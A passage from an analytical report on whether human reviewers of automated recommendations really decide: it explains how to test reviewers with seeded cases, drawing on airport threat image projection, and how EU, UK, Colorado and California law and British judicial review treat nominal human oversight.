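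Re-decision is harder to interpret where officials can reasonably disagree. Two careful people may differ over whether a claimant had a good reason for applying late, so a different second answer doesn't prove the first one wrong. The agency can still use such disagreement to test whether recommendations influence reviewers, even if it doesn't know which answers are correct. Suppose two officials decide a set of these cases separately, without seeing the system's recommendations, and reach different answers in 8% of them. In each of those cases at least one official must differ from the system, so unaided officials depart from it at least 4% of the time on average. If reviewers who see the recommendation depart from it in only 0.1% of similar cases, it is almost certainly influencing them.

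The EDPS suggests a related test for decisions that aren't urgent. The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the system's recommendation, and the agency then counts how often the reviewer switches to the system's answer. Some switches will be improvements, so the agency needs to check a few of them against the case file.

### Seeded cases

Seeded cases solve the shortage of known errors because the agency plants the errors itself. A reviewer who catches 12 of 30 planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 40%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 58%. The estimate doesn't depend on the system's error rate.

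The interval is wide but excludes 70%. A reviewer who really catches 70% of errors would score 12 or lower only about once in 1,600 tests. The agency can therefore conclude that this reviewer is below standard, though it does not know whether they catch a quarter of the errors or more than half.

A catch rate is not enough on its own, because a reviewer who overrides every recommendation would score 100%. The same problem arises in research on airport security. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* uses signal detection theory, which separates four outcomes according to whether a threat is present and whether the screener reports one. The agency also needs control cases, in which it knows the recommendation is right.

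Suppose the reviewer who caught 12 of 30 also changes 3 of 100 control cases. The catch rate is then about 13 times the rate of needless changes. When 5% of recommendations are wrong, it would have to be 19 times that rate for the reviewer to correct as many recommendations as they spoil. Ten reviewers like this one would correct 200 wrong recommendations a month and spoil 285 right ones. The 3% is a rough figure because it is based on only three needless changes, so the agency should test more control cases before concluding that the reviewer does harm.

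Planted errors may also be easier to find than the system's own. For software testing, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the builder's real flaws by its miss rate on flaws that someone else planted. If the agency's reviewers miss 60% of planted errors but re-decision shows that they miss 90% of real ones, the ratio is 1.5. They would then be correcting 50 of the month's 500 wrong recommendations, not the 200 estimated from the planted errors. The agency can narrow this gap by copying errors that re-decisions and appeals have exposed, though it can't copy kinds of error nobody has found.

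### How large a sample a trigger needs

Suppose the agency wants a test that flags a reviewer who catches 40% of errors but not one who catches 70%. If it uses ten seeded cases and flags anyone who catches five or fewer, it would wrongly flag the competent reviewer in 15% of tests and miss the poor one in 17%. With 30 cases and a threshold of 16 or fewer, those error rates fall to 4% and 5%. A reviewer who catches 55% of errors would still be flagged about half the time. Adding more cases would narrow the range of catch rates for which the test is unreliable, but would not eliminate it.

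At a 4% false-alarm rate, ten competent reviewers who each take a test every month would produce about five false alarms a year. If the agency responded to each by re-deciding that reviewer's 1,000 files, it would needlessly re-decide nearly 5,000 files and put good staff under suspicion. It could instead give a second test to anyone who fails and act only on a second failure, which would reduce false alarms to about one every five years. However, this would delay action, and a reviewer who catches 40% would escape detection about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

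The agency can pool the results to judge the whole system. If the ten reviewers together catch 120 of 300 seeded cases, the interval for the catch rate narrows to about 35% to 46%. The agency should also keep the individual scores, since the average can be tolerable even if one reviewer approves everything.

### Threat image projection at airports

Many airports routinely test screeners with seeded cases. Real bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that screeners get almost no feedback from them, so threat image projection (TIP) inserts pre-recorded threats into the X-ray images screeners see at work. TIP tests whether screeners notice a threat, not whether they resist a wrong recommendation, so it is more useful as a model for testing reviewers than as evidence about automation bias.

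The main European rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), and the UK keeps its own version. A TIP system can project a threat into the image of the bag in the machine, or show a complete image of a different bag with a threat inside. Nothing may warn the screener beforehand. Afterwards a message reveals that it was a test, whether or not the screener spotted the threat. The equipment records each screener's results and must be able to keep them for at least 12 months. Where an airport uses complete images, its library must be large enough that a screener can reasonably expect not to see the same image twice within 12 months. The aviation authority must regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date.

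*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* also lets TIP count towards screeners' regular training, but only if the library has at least 6,000 images showing at least 1,500 different threat articles and the screener spends at least a third of their working hours on the equipment. The benefits agency would need a far smaller library, but seeding 30 cases a month without repeats would still mean preparing 360 a year.

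Test images do not always look realistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 test images from one European airport. After correcting for how they drew the sample, they found that 34% of images looked unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through other objects or lay at an odd angle. Others were in places where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with a threat among loose items in a tray, but 8% of those with a threat in a bag.

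Screeners at that airport detected 88% of test images on average. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real threats they would detect, because unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They still consider the scores useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on TIP also do better on a separate certification test. The share of unrealistic images may be higher than reported, because the study's raters could report only flaws they consciously noticed.

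People miss rare targets more often than common ones, and one purpose of TIP is to make threats less rare. Seeding wrong recommendations has a similar effect. If the system is wrong in 0.5% of cases, adding 30 seeded errors to 1,000 real cases raises the share of wrong recommendations to 3.4%. Regular seeding might therefore make reviewers more alert, but an agency that tests once and then stops could overestimate their normal performance.

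At many European airports, a screener whose score falls below a minimum must take extra training and pass an image test before going back to work. This rule sets a fixed consequence for the screener but does not address bags the screener has already cleared. A benefits agency, by contrast, can also reopen files that its reviewers have already decided.

The United States has had trouble keeping its tests running and secret. Transportation Security Administration (TSA) policy required remedial training for any screener who fell below a monthly TIP target. But *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that nearly 14% of airports reported no TIP data for 2013. Some had switched TIP off because it was incompatible with new X-ray machines, and the TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had submitted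 results. The GAO has since marked its recommendation on the missing data as implemented.

The TSA also sent people through checkpoints with prohibited items. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat these covert tests at 40 airports, and screeners did worse than in the tests run by local TSA staff. Early results supported officials' suspicion that the local tests had not stayed secret. One small airport had struggled to find role players whom the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap later shrank, which officials attributed to better communication with the airports about the findings.

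Reviewers in a benefits office could learn to spot test files from an odd reference number or a warning from a colleague. To limit this, the agency can vary when it tests, build the test files from real ones and have people outside the office run the tests. If a reviewer does well on test files but deciding their other cases again keeps revealing errors they left uncorrected, they may have learned to recognise the tests.

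### What the British and European regulators recommend

*Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), covers both the system and its reviewers. The ICO expects an organisation to test the system's outputs on a documented sample, with a target accuracy and an acceptable tolerance, and to report the results to senior management. The organisation should also log overrides with the reasons for them, give reviewers enough time, training and independence, and have a way to re-review decisions, for example if one reviewer is "rogue".

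The toolkit's other options include a "fall back" for when reviewers find a problem that casts doubt on the system's competence. Developers would have an agreed period to fix the problem, and the organisation might meanwhile move to manual decisions or add a manual check after automated processing. Another option is "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information. The toolkit's wording is confusing, but this seems meant to test whether reviewers will disagree with the AI when they should.

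These are sensible parts of a fallback, but the accuracy targets apply to the system rather than to the reviewers. The ICO does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or say how many test cases to use. An organisation could meet the listed expectations without ever placing a test case among the real ones.

The EDPS pays more attention to the reviewer. It recommends regular external audits of how far operators depend on the system, whether they have enough time and information, and whether the organisation welcomes challenge. For critical decisions it suggests a second person, who can either check the first decision or decide separately at the same time, though only a separate decision gives an independent comparison. The EDPS also recommends "awareness checkpoints", such as simulated anomalies, and gives TIP as an example. It calls for standard measures of oversight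 performance but proposes no thresholds, so for now an organisation that follows either regulator has to choose its own.

### Protecting claimants and avoiding needless overrides

A seeded case must never change what happens to a real person. At an airport the risk is small, because a message reveals the test at once and must not cover the image of the bag. In a benefits office, planting a false recommendation in a live claim could leave the claimant without money if the reviewer misses it. An invented claimant is safer, but the agency could still send out a payment or feed the false outcome into the data used to update the system. The agency should use invented or closed files, and its software should stop each one before any letter, payment or change to a record. Seeded cases also affect claimants indirectly, by leaving reviewers less time for real claims. At ten minutes a file, a reviewer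 who gets 30 seeded cases a month spends five hours on them.

Measuring overrides can lead reviewers to make needless ones, particularly if managers worry that a low rate will make decisions look automated in law. A reviewer could meet a 3% override target without reading any files, by changing decisions at random. Seeded tests are harder to pass this way, because such a reviewer would catch only about 3% of the planted errors. But a reviewer who is afraid of missing a planted error may override whenever in doubt. The agency should therefore set no target for overrides and give wrongly overridden control cases as much weight as missed errors.

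## When does the law treat a reviewed decision as an automated one?

Managers have reason to worry that a low override rate will make their decisions look automated. In the EU and the UK, data protection law imposes extra duties for solely automated decisions, and those duties still apply if a reviewer only signs what the system proposed. Colorado and California have recently written rules that cover nominal review in other ways.

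### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Regulators treat this as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Any organisation that takes such decisions must also tell people that it does so and give them meaningful information about the logic.

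Suppose the reviewers in the imaginary benefits agency approve everything. The agency then needs a law that authorises automated benefit decisions, since it has no contract with claimants, and people who need the money can hardly consent freely. Without such a law, all 10,000 decisions in the month breach Article 22, including the 9,500 that were right. If the reviewers had really decided the cases, Article 22 would not have applied. The legal test is how the agency reached its decisions, so the system's accuracy doesn't help it.

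In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to EU technology law. The proposal would replace the right with a list of conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions. It would also make clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. It keeps the word "solely", so an organisation would still have to ask whether its reviewers were really involved. The proposal has no effect unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, so anyone applying Article 22 will need to check whether they have.

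### SCHUFA and scores that others rely on

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that predicts whether a person will repay. After a lender refused one applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained the method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information while the lender made the decision.

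The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give the person a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal in almost every instance. The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in protection, because an applicant could have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The lender formally made the decision but didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did know, said it decided nothing.

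The judgment makes it harder for an organisation to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having another organisation's staff review its scores. If the benefits agency bought its recommendations from a supplier and its reviewers almost always followed them, the law could treat the supplier as the one making automated decisions. But the court did not say how heavily reviewers must rely on a score for this to apply. An agreement rate can't show how heavily they relied on it, because a loan officer may reach the same answer as the score independently. It is less certain how far the reasoning extends to a score that an organisation produces for its own staff, because only one organisation is involved.

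### The Dutch regulator's guidance

Article 22 does not define meaningful involvement. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tried to clarify the term in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation draft published in March 2025. The draft starts from guidelines in which the EU's privacy regulators warn that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". It then discusses what would make a review meaningful.

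Under the draft, reviewers must consider all the data relevant to the decision, which may include facts the algorithm never had. If they aren't free to judge whether other facts matter, the decision could still count as solely automated. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer quickly notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another, a misplaced comma makes an amount look fraudulent. An address field may also be empty because the person's address is protected. A reviewer who sees only the flag can't correct any of these mistakes.

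The draft also deals with pressure on the reviewer. An insurer's intermediary might tell its reviewers not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. A precise number can also intimidate reviewers. Someone who has interviewed a job applicant and found them a poor leader may start to doubt this when an algorithm has given the applicant a 9 for leadership based on a cover letter. Other parts of the draft cover automation bias, the order in which reviewers see the data, workload, authority, training and testing.

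The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says its draft is not a checklist and that the circumstances of each case are decisive. That is sensible, but it makes borderline cases hard to predict. Poland's job counsellors, for example, met each person and could change the profile, but they had little time, and some managers discouraged changes. Two careful lawyers could establish all of these facts using the draft's questions and still disagree about whether the counsellors' involvement was meaningful.

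### Uber's drivers

Two Dutch cases about drivers whose accounts Uber deactivated are easy to confuse. In the earlier one, drivers challenged deactivations for suspected fraud, and Uber answered that its staff had reviewed the decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that this review was little more than symbolic, so it treated the decisions as automated ones under Article 22.

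The later case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French privacy regulator through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. The Dutch regulator took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers they flagged for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the low ratings persisted, the deactivation became permanent. The regulator found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

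Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, reported the fine on 21 August and described it as the second largest under the GDPR. Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed, so no court has yet given a final ruling. The company says its current policies include human review and let drivers contest a suspension.

The regulator found no human involvement at all, so the fine is little help in judging how good a review has to be. The 2023 judgment is a better guide. If anyone challenges Uber's current process, the dispute will probably be about whether its reviewers now do more than those whose work the Amsterdam court dismissed as symbolic.

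The fine is relevant to timing because drivers lost their Uber income while an account was inactive, even if the company later restored it. An organisation that lets a system act before a person checks may therefore have made an automated decision before the reviewer opens the file. The benefits agency would run this risk if its software stopped a payment as soon as it flagged a claim and an official looked at the claim two weeks later.

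### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. In Article 22A, the law itself now defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Article 22D allows a minister to specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

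The new law is clearer about nominal review than the old one, but makes it matter less. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill*, written while the bill was before Parliament, explained that the bill would remove the rule limiting solely automated decisions to three situations. Article 22B keeps tight limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. For most other decisions, an organisation may automate if it provides the safeguards in Article 22C. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

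The ICO says that employers using recruitment tools may choose between meaningful human involvement and solely automated decisions with these safeguards. The advantage is that an employer that knows its recruiters have no time to review applications properly can say so and provide the safeguards, instead of pretending that the recruiters decide. The disadvantage is that applicants who don't use their rights get no human judgement at all.

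Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in a report on 14 September 2026 that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

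The committee's standard is demanding because a reviewer can have all the documents and still let the score influence how they read them, as the experiments with judges suggest. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) also calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee's recommendations have not yet changed Articles 22A to 22D. The government had two months to reply, and the deadline passed without any commitments, according to *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, a page by Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the inquiry.

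### Colorado's presumption

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when an automated system's output "materially influences" an important decision in a field such as employment, housing, lending or public benefits, whether or not the decision was solely automated. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or recommending what to do with them. The law clearly covers decisions by a reviewer who approves everything, and it may also cover decisions by a reviewer who thinks hard and gives the score some weight.

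The statute applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. An organisation that uses a covered system must give notice of it and send anyone who gets an adverse outcome a plain description of the system's role within 30 days. The person can then ask how to correct wrong data and request "meaningful human review", though the organisation has to provide the review only as far as is commercially reasonable. The statute defines this review in more detail than the GDPR does. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and be trained for the task. The reviewer must also understand the main factors behind the output and not "default to the system output".

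The state's attorney general adopted rules under the statute in November 2026. Staney (2026) explains Rule 6.2 in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a blog post for recruiters that quotes the adopted text. A system's score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or during that decision. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had enough time, authority and expertise to do so. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence.

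In the rules' hiring example, a manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. The employer can't rebut it if the manager hires the first name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

This gives employers a reason to keep evidence that nominal review doesn't produce, though that evidence is imperfect. An hour with the work samples shows that the manager had an independent basis for deciding, but the score may still have affected how the manager read them. A judgement that the manager recorded before seeing the score would be more convincing. Decisions against the output are weaker evidence, because an employer could make a few at random.

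Businesses argued about the presumption before the attorney general adopted it. An August draft offered two versions, and Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, noted that they differed mainly in how hard the presumption would be to rebut. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that the October draft went beyond the statute in several places and asked the state to narrow the presumption. The Chamber also asked for at least twelve months to comply and a published estimate of the costs. That last request seems fair, since documenting every review will take time that recruiters could otherwise spend reviewing.

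If someone requests a human review under the adopted rules, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist". This requires more than a right to human intervention alone, because the second reviewer can't ask the same system again. But the second reviewer may still know what the system first recommended, so the second decision isn't necessarily independent.

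The statute has large gaps. It excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review of administrative processing, even though a summary that omits a payslip can decide a claim just as a score can. It also has an exception for fraud prevention, and Michigan's MIDAS system and many of Uber's deactivations concerned suspected fraud. Except in employment matters, most of the statute does not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, and insurers have separate provisions, so a process like the one Cigna used to deny claims would probably fall outside it.

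Enforcement may be light. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and an organisation usually gets 60 days to fix a violation first, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time. Staney reports that, as of early December 2026, the rules had been adopted but were not final. A court order has also suspended enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI.

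### California's two tests

California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. It covers only discipline and dismissal, and applies from 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with supporting information, such as personnel records, examples of the person's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

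If the review fails, SB 947 removes the recommendation from the decision, whereas the other laws mostly give the person additional rights after a decision. Under SB 947, the worker also gets a written notice afterwards stating that the employer relied primarily on a system and that a human corroborated the result.

The answer depends on how seriously the reviewer looks for corroboration. In a 2018 letter about a dismissed warehouse worker in Baltimore, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system tracked productivity and automatically generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon said that supervisors could override it. Suppose a similar system in California flags a worker for too many idle minutes, and a supervisor confirms the figure in the scanner log. The system took the figure from that log, so the check would reveal only a copying error. SmarterArticles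 makes the same criticism of reviewers who check a machine's output against the machine's own numbers. A supervisor who asked the worker might learn that the scanner had been broken.

An employer could also argue that its manager relied mainly on their own judgement and used the system only as a second opinion. It would then see no need to corroborate the output or notify the worker, who may never learn that there was a system to complain about. An earlier bill would have required advance notice, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Only public authorities can enforce the new act, and the maximum penalty is $500 per violation, so a large employer might find occasional penalties cheaper than thorough reviews.

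California's privacy regulations, which take effect on 1 January 2027, are closer to Article 22. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover systems that a business uses to make significant decisions without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If nobody meets all three conditions, the business generally must offer an opt-out or an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. The regulations apply only to businesses above certain size or data thresholds, whereas Colorado's law has no such limit and also covers nonprofits.

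### Who has to prove that the review was real?

| Law | What the reviewer or employer must show | Who has to show it | If the review was nominal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Meaningful involvement, judged by information, authority, time and competence | The organisation, when a regulator or court asks | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Meaningful involvement, taking account of profiling | The organisation, when a regulator or court asks | The organisation must provide the Article 22C safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data |
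| Colorado, SB 26-189 and Rule 6.2 | An independent review of substantial other information, with enough time, authority and expertise | The organisation, which has to rebut a presumption | The organisation owes notice, an explanation and, on request, correction and human review |
| California, SB 947 | Supporting information that corroborates the output | The employer before it acts, though the state has to bring any case | The employer may not use the output and risks a penalty |

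The GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply with its principles, so an agency can't defend itself just by pointing to a reviewer's signature. But it may never have to produce the evidence unless someone challenges it, which gives it an incentive not to test its reviewers. If it runs seeded cases and finds a catch rate of 5%, a claimant's lawyer could use that result to argue that its decisions are automated.

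Colorado's presumption reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. An employer that has kept no evidence can't rebut the presumption. However, the evidence on Colorado's list mostly describes what reviewers did and what they had, such as time, authority and other information. An employer can collect all of that without finding out whether its reviewers notice wrong recommendations.

### Weak review and late remedies

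A ruling that a decision was really automated usually comes late for the people affected. The incidents behind the Uber fine took place between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board (Gore-Langton gives 2020 to 2022), so even the latest happened more than three years before the regulator announced the fine. The fine does not itself repay the income that drivers lost. A benefits claimant who can't pay this month's rent needs a quicker remedy.

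Most cases also start with a complaint, and nominal review is hard to see from outside, so an organisation that imitates human review well is less likely to be challenged. The French drivers knew they had lost access to their accounts, and they had an organisation to bring their complaints together. A claimant who gets a letter signed by an official has no reason to suspect that the official spent five seconds on the file. Regulators can investigate without a complaint, but they first have to find the organisation responsible.

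The hardest cases involve review that is weak but real. Suppose the benefits agency's reviewers open some of the files and catch 100 of the month's 500 wrong recommendations. A court would have difficulty calling this review purely symbolic. If it found the reviewers' involvement meaningful, Article 22 would not apply to any of the decisions, including the 400 that were still wrong. The agency could therefore avoid its extra duties by replacing useless review with poor review. Colorado's test is better here because the law can still apply when reviewers did some work, but an agency can also leave its scope by documenting enough independent review.

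Raising the standard for "meaningful" involvement would catch more weak review, but setting it too high would remove a reason to keep fairly good reviewers. If involvement counted only when reviewers caught nearly every error, an organisation with fairly good reviewers would gain no legal benefit from them, and in the UK it could automate openly and provide the safeguards instead. A sliding scale would reflect differences in review quality better than a single threshold. For example, the law could require more explanation and easier appeals as reviewers' measured catch rate falls.

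The remedies in Article 22, the UK's Article 22C and Colorado's statute have a weakness when the first review was nominal, because they let the person ask for human review, which the organisation had supposedly already provided. If the second reviewer works under the same conditions as the first, the person may only get another nominal review. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that the components of its guidance are also relevant to this later intervention.

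## What does administrative law do when an official did not really decide?

Public bodies must also follow administrative law, a much older set of rules that governs how they use their powers. In Britain, people enforce it mainly through judicial review, in which a court examines how an official reached a decision. The court checks whether the official had the power to make the decision, followed a fair procedure, considered the right things and stayed within the range of reasonable outcomes. It doesn't usually decide whether the decision was right. When a statute gives an official a choice, the official has to make that choice and can't leave it to someone or something else.

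These rules apply whether or not a decision was solely automated, so a claimant can use them against a reviewer who did some work but too little. They generally don't apply to private companies such as Cigna or Uber. Judges developed the main doctrines decades before any agency used machine learning. In *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, Kazim and Tomlinson (2023) identified several that could apply to officials who defer to a machine, but noted that the courts had not yet used them this way.

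### Policies that officials follow blindly

Officials may follow a policy, but they must stay willing to depart from it. A 1966 statute allowed the Board of Trade to pay grants towards new equipment, normally 20% of the cost, but the Board had a rule against paying for any item under £25. British Oxygen, a maker of industrial gases, spent more than £4 million in three years on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, so it stood to lose more than £800,000 in grants under the rule.

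In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (House of Lords, 1970), Lord Reid held that the Board could have such a rule. He said that a large authority that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly have developed a precise policy, and he saw no objection to this as long as the authority was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The Board's officials had carefully considered the company's arguments, so the company lost on this point.

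Lawyers call the opposite error fettering a discretion. Reviewers in the imaginary benefits agency commit it if a claimant with something new to say can't reach anyone willing to depart from the recommendation. A manager who bans overrides, as some did in Poland's job centres, makes that outcome certain. Reviewers don't commit the error merely by following nearly every recommendation.

However, British Oxygen knew what to argue against, because the Board had told it about the £25 limit in a letter. A claimant whom an algorithm has marked for refusal because of a pattern across many data fields may have no idea which fact to dispute, so an official's willingness to listen would help them much less.

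In the lecture *AI and Public Law*, Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, suggests that the rule against fettering may sometimes limit AI to assisting officials, for example by flagging cases for closer attention. He doubts that current AI is suited to judgements such as whether a person is "of good character". But he adds that judges increasingly value consistent policies, and that people sometimes have a right to a decision under the policy an authority has adopted. The agency could therefore defend a low override rate as equal treatment. That defence is good for an income calculation but poor when the official must judge whether a claimant had a good reason for applying late.

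Courts also hear the opposite complaint, that officials have too much freedom. In *Thompson and Carlo* (2026), the High Court upheld the London police's use of live facial recognition. According to the New Law Journal's *Courts tighten scrutiny of AI and public power* (2026), the court found that clear safeguards and proportionality requirements governed its use, and that broad discretion is not automatically unlawful. Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, a legal blog post, describes the case as the courts' first discussion of AI in public decision-making in more than five years. The court's reasoning concerns the rules for using the cameras, so it offers little guidance on how carefully an officer must check a match.

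### Decisions that somebody else dictates

An official may lawfully take advice unless the adviser in effect dictates the result. Sales cites *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970) for this point. In that case, the judge left the housing minister free to make planning policy but held that a policy could not dictate how he used his discretion. Sales also gives the example of a Home Secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" on other people's advice without making his own decision.

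A reviewer who approves whatever the system proposes is in much the same position as that Home Secretary. The agency might answer that it chose the system and adopted its method as its own. A later case that cited *Lavender* gives this answer some support. Ealing council objected to the Audit Commission's plan to use another body's assessment of the council's performance, and a court held that the commission could use it because the other body had the appropriate skills. By analogy, an agency could rely on a system it had tested thoroughly for the task. The analogy is weaker if the statute requires an official to judge each claim, because expertise in one part of a decision doesn't authorise anyone to make the whole decision.

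According to Sales, using AI could be lawful if the human decision-maker can show that they exercised meaningful, more than token, oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. These conditions closely resemble the tests in data protection guidance, so the same records would often help an agency meet both. However, the conditions come from a lecture, so courts do not have to apply them.

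Nominal review also raises the question of whether the agency has the power to let a machine decide. British courts accept that authorised officials may use many of the powers that statutes give to their minister, but Sales warns against assuming that this extends to automated systems. He thinks the problem may be minor where a human actively decides with help from AI. An agency whose reviewers approve everything can't safely rely on that view, because its reviewers do not actually decide.

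### The duty to inquire

An official must also take reasonable steps to get the information needed for the decision. The leading case, decided in 1976, concerned schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools, but after an election the new council decided to keep them. It then had little time to select pupils for the coming school year, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the new plan unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the previous one.

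Lord Diplock examined whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them, so Lord Diplock concluded that he had not adequately informed himself.

Kazim and Tomlinson apply this duty to the individual reviewer, who may breach it by relying so heavily on a prompt that they never learn the facts of the case. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that where AI materially influences a decision, reasonable inquiry should also cover the system's suitability and reliability. How much an authority must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily its officials rely on the output.

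Under Huq's argument, an agency couldn't defend itself just by showing that a reviewer had read the claimant's file. It might also have to know how often the system is wrong for similar claimants. The inquiry could extend to the reviewers as well, though this goes further than Huq does. If the agency relies on reviewers to correct 500 wrong recommendations a month, it needs to know what share of them the reviewers catch. Data protection law can discourage an agency from testing its reviewers, but under a duty to inquire, choosing not to test them would count against the agency.

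The obstacle is that, as Huq explains, it is mainly for the authority to decide what to investigate and how far. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. An agency with a supplier's accuracy report and a training programme might pass that test without ever having used a seeded case.

Paul Craig, a leading scholar of administrative law, questions whether the usual standard is strict enough and would make the duty of inquiry more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the standard can stay as it is, because information about a system becomes more central to a rational decision as officials rely on it more. Huq's approach is easier for a judge to adopt because it needs no new test, but a judge could accept all of Huq's reasoning and still find a thin inquiry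 rational. Courts may be able to require more inquiry in some fields. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, reads a recent ruling on immigration detention, which did not concern AI, as placing a heavier duty of inquiry on the Home Secretary in certain cases.

A 2020 ruling by the Hague District Court contains a much stronger objection to opaque systems. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, describes how the court quoted official advice about "self-learning" systems. According to that advice, the user of such a system does not understand why it links one thing to another, so a public body that bases its actions even partly on the system can't properly justify them. This seems too strong as a general rule. An official who uses a risk score only to choose which file to open first, and then refuses the claim because of the claimant's payslips,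 can justify the refusal in full. The objection is fair when the official has no reason to refuse apart from the score.

### Proving that nobody decided

A claimant who wants to use these doctrines usually has little evidence beyond the decision letter. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people often do not know that AI has been used in a way that affects them. A claimant who does suspect it must normally start a case promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds for it arose.

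Judicial review makes it hard to examine a reviewer's state of mind. Judges rely mainly on written statements, seldom hear witnesses, and don't ordinarily order the authority to hand over documents. They also tend to refuse requests for documents that would contradict the authority's evidence, unless something before them suggests that the evidence may be inaccurate. If the benefits agency states that an officer considered the claim and refused it, the claimant will struggle to show that the officer spent only five seconds on it.

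In return, the authority owes the court a duty of candour, so it must explain the relevant facts and its reasoning even where this damages its case. This duty could lead it to disclose a log of review times or a disappointing test result. The duty is less useful if the authority has never measured anything, because it has no damaging results to disclose.

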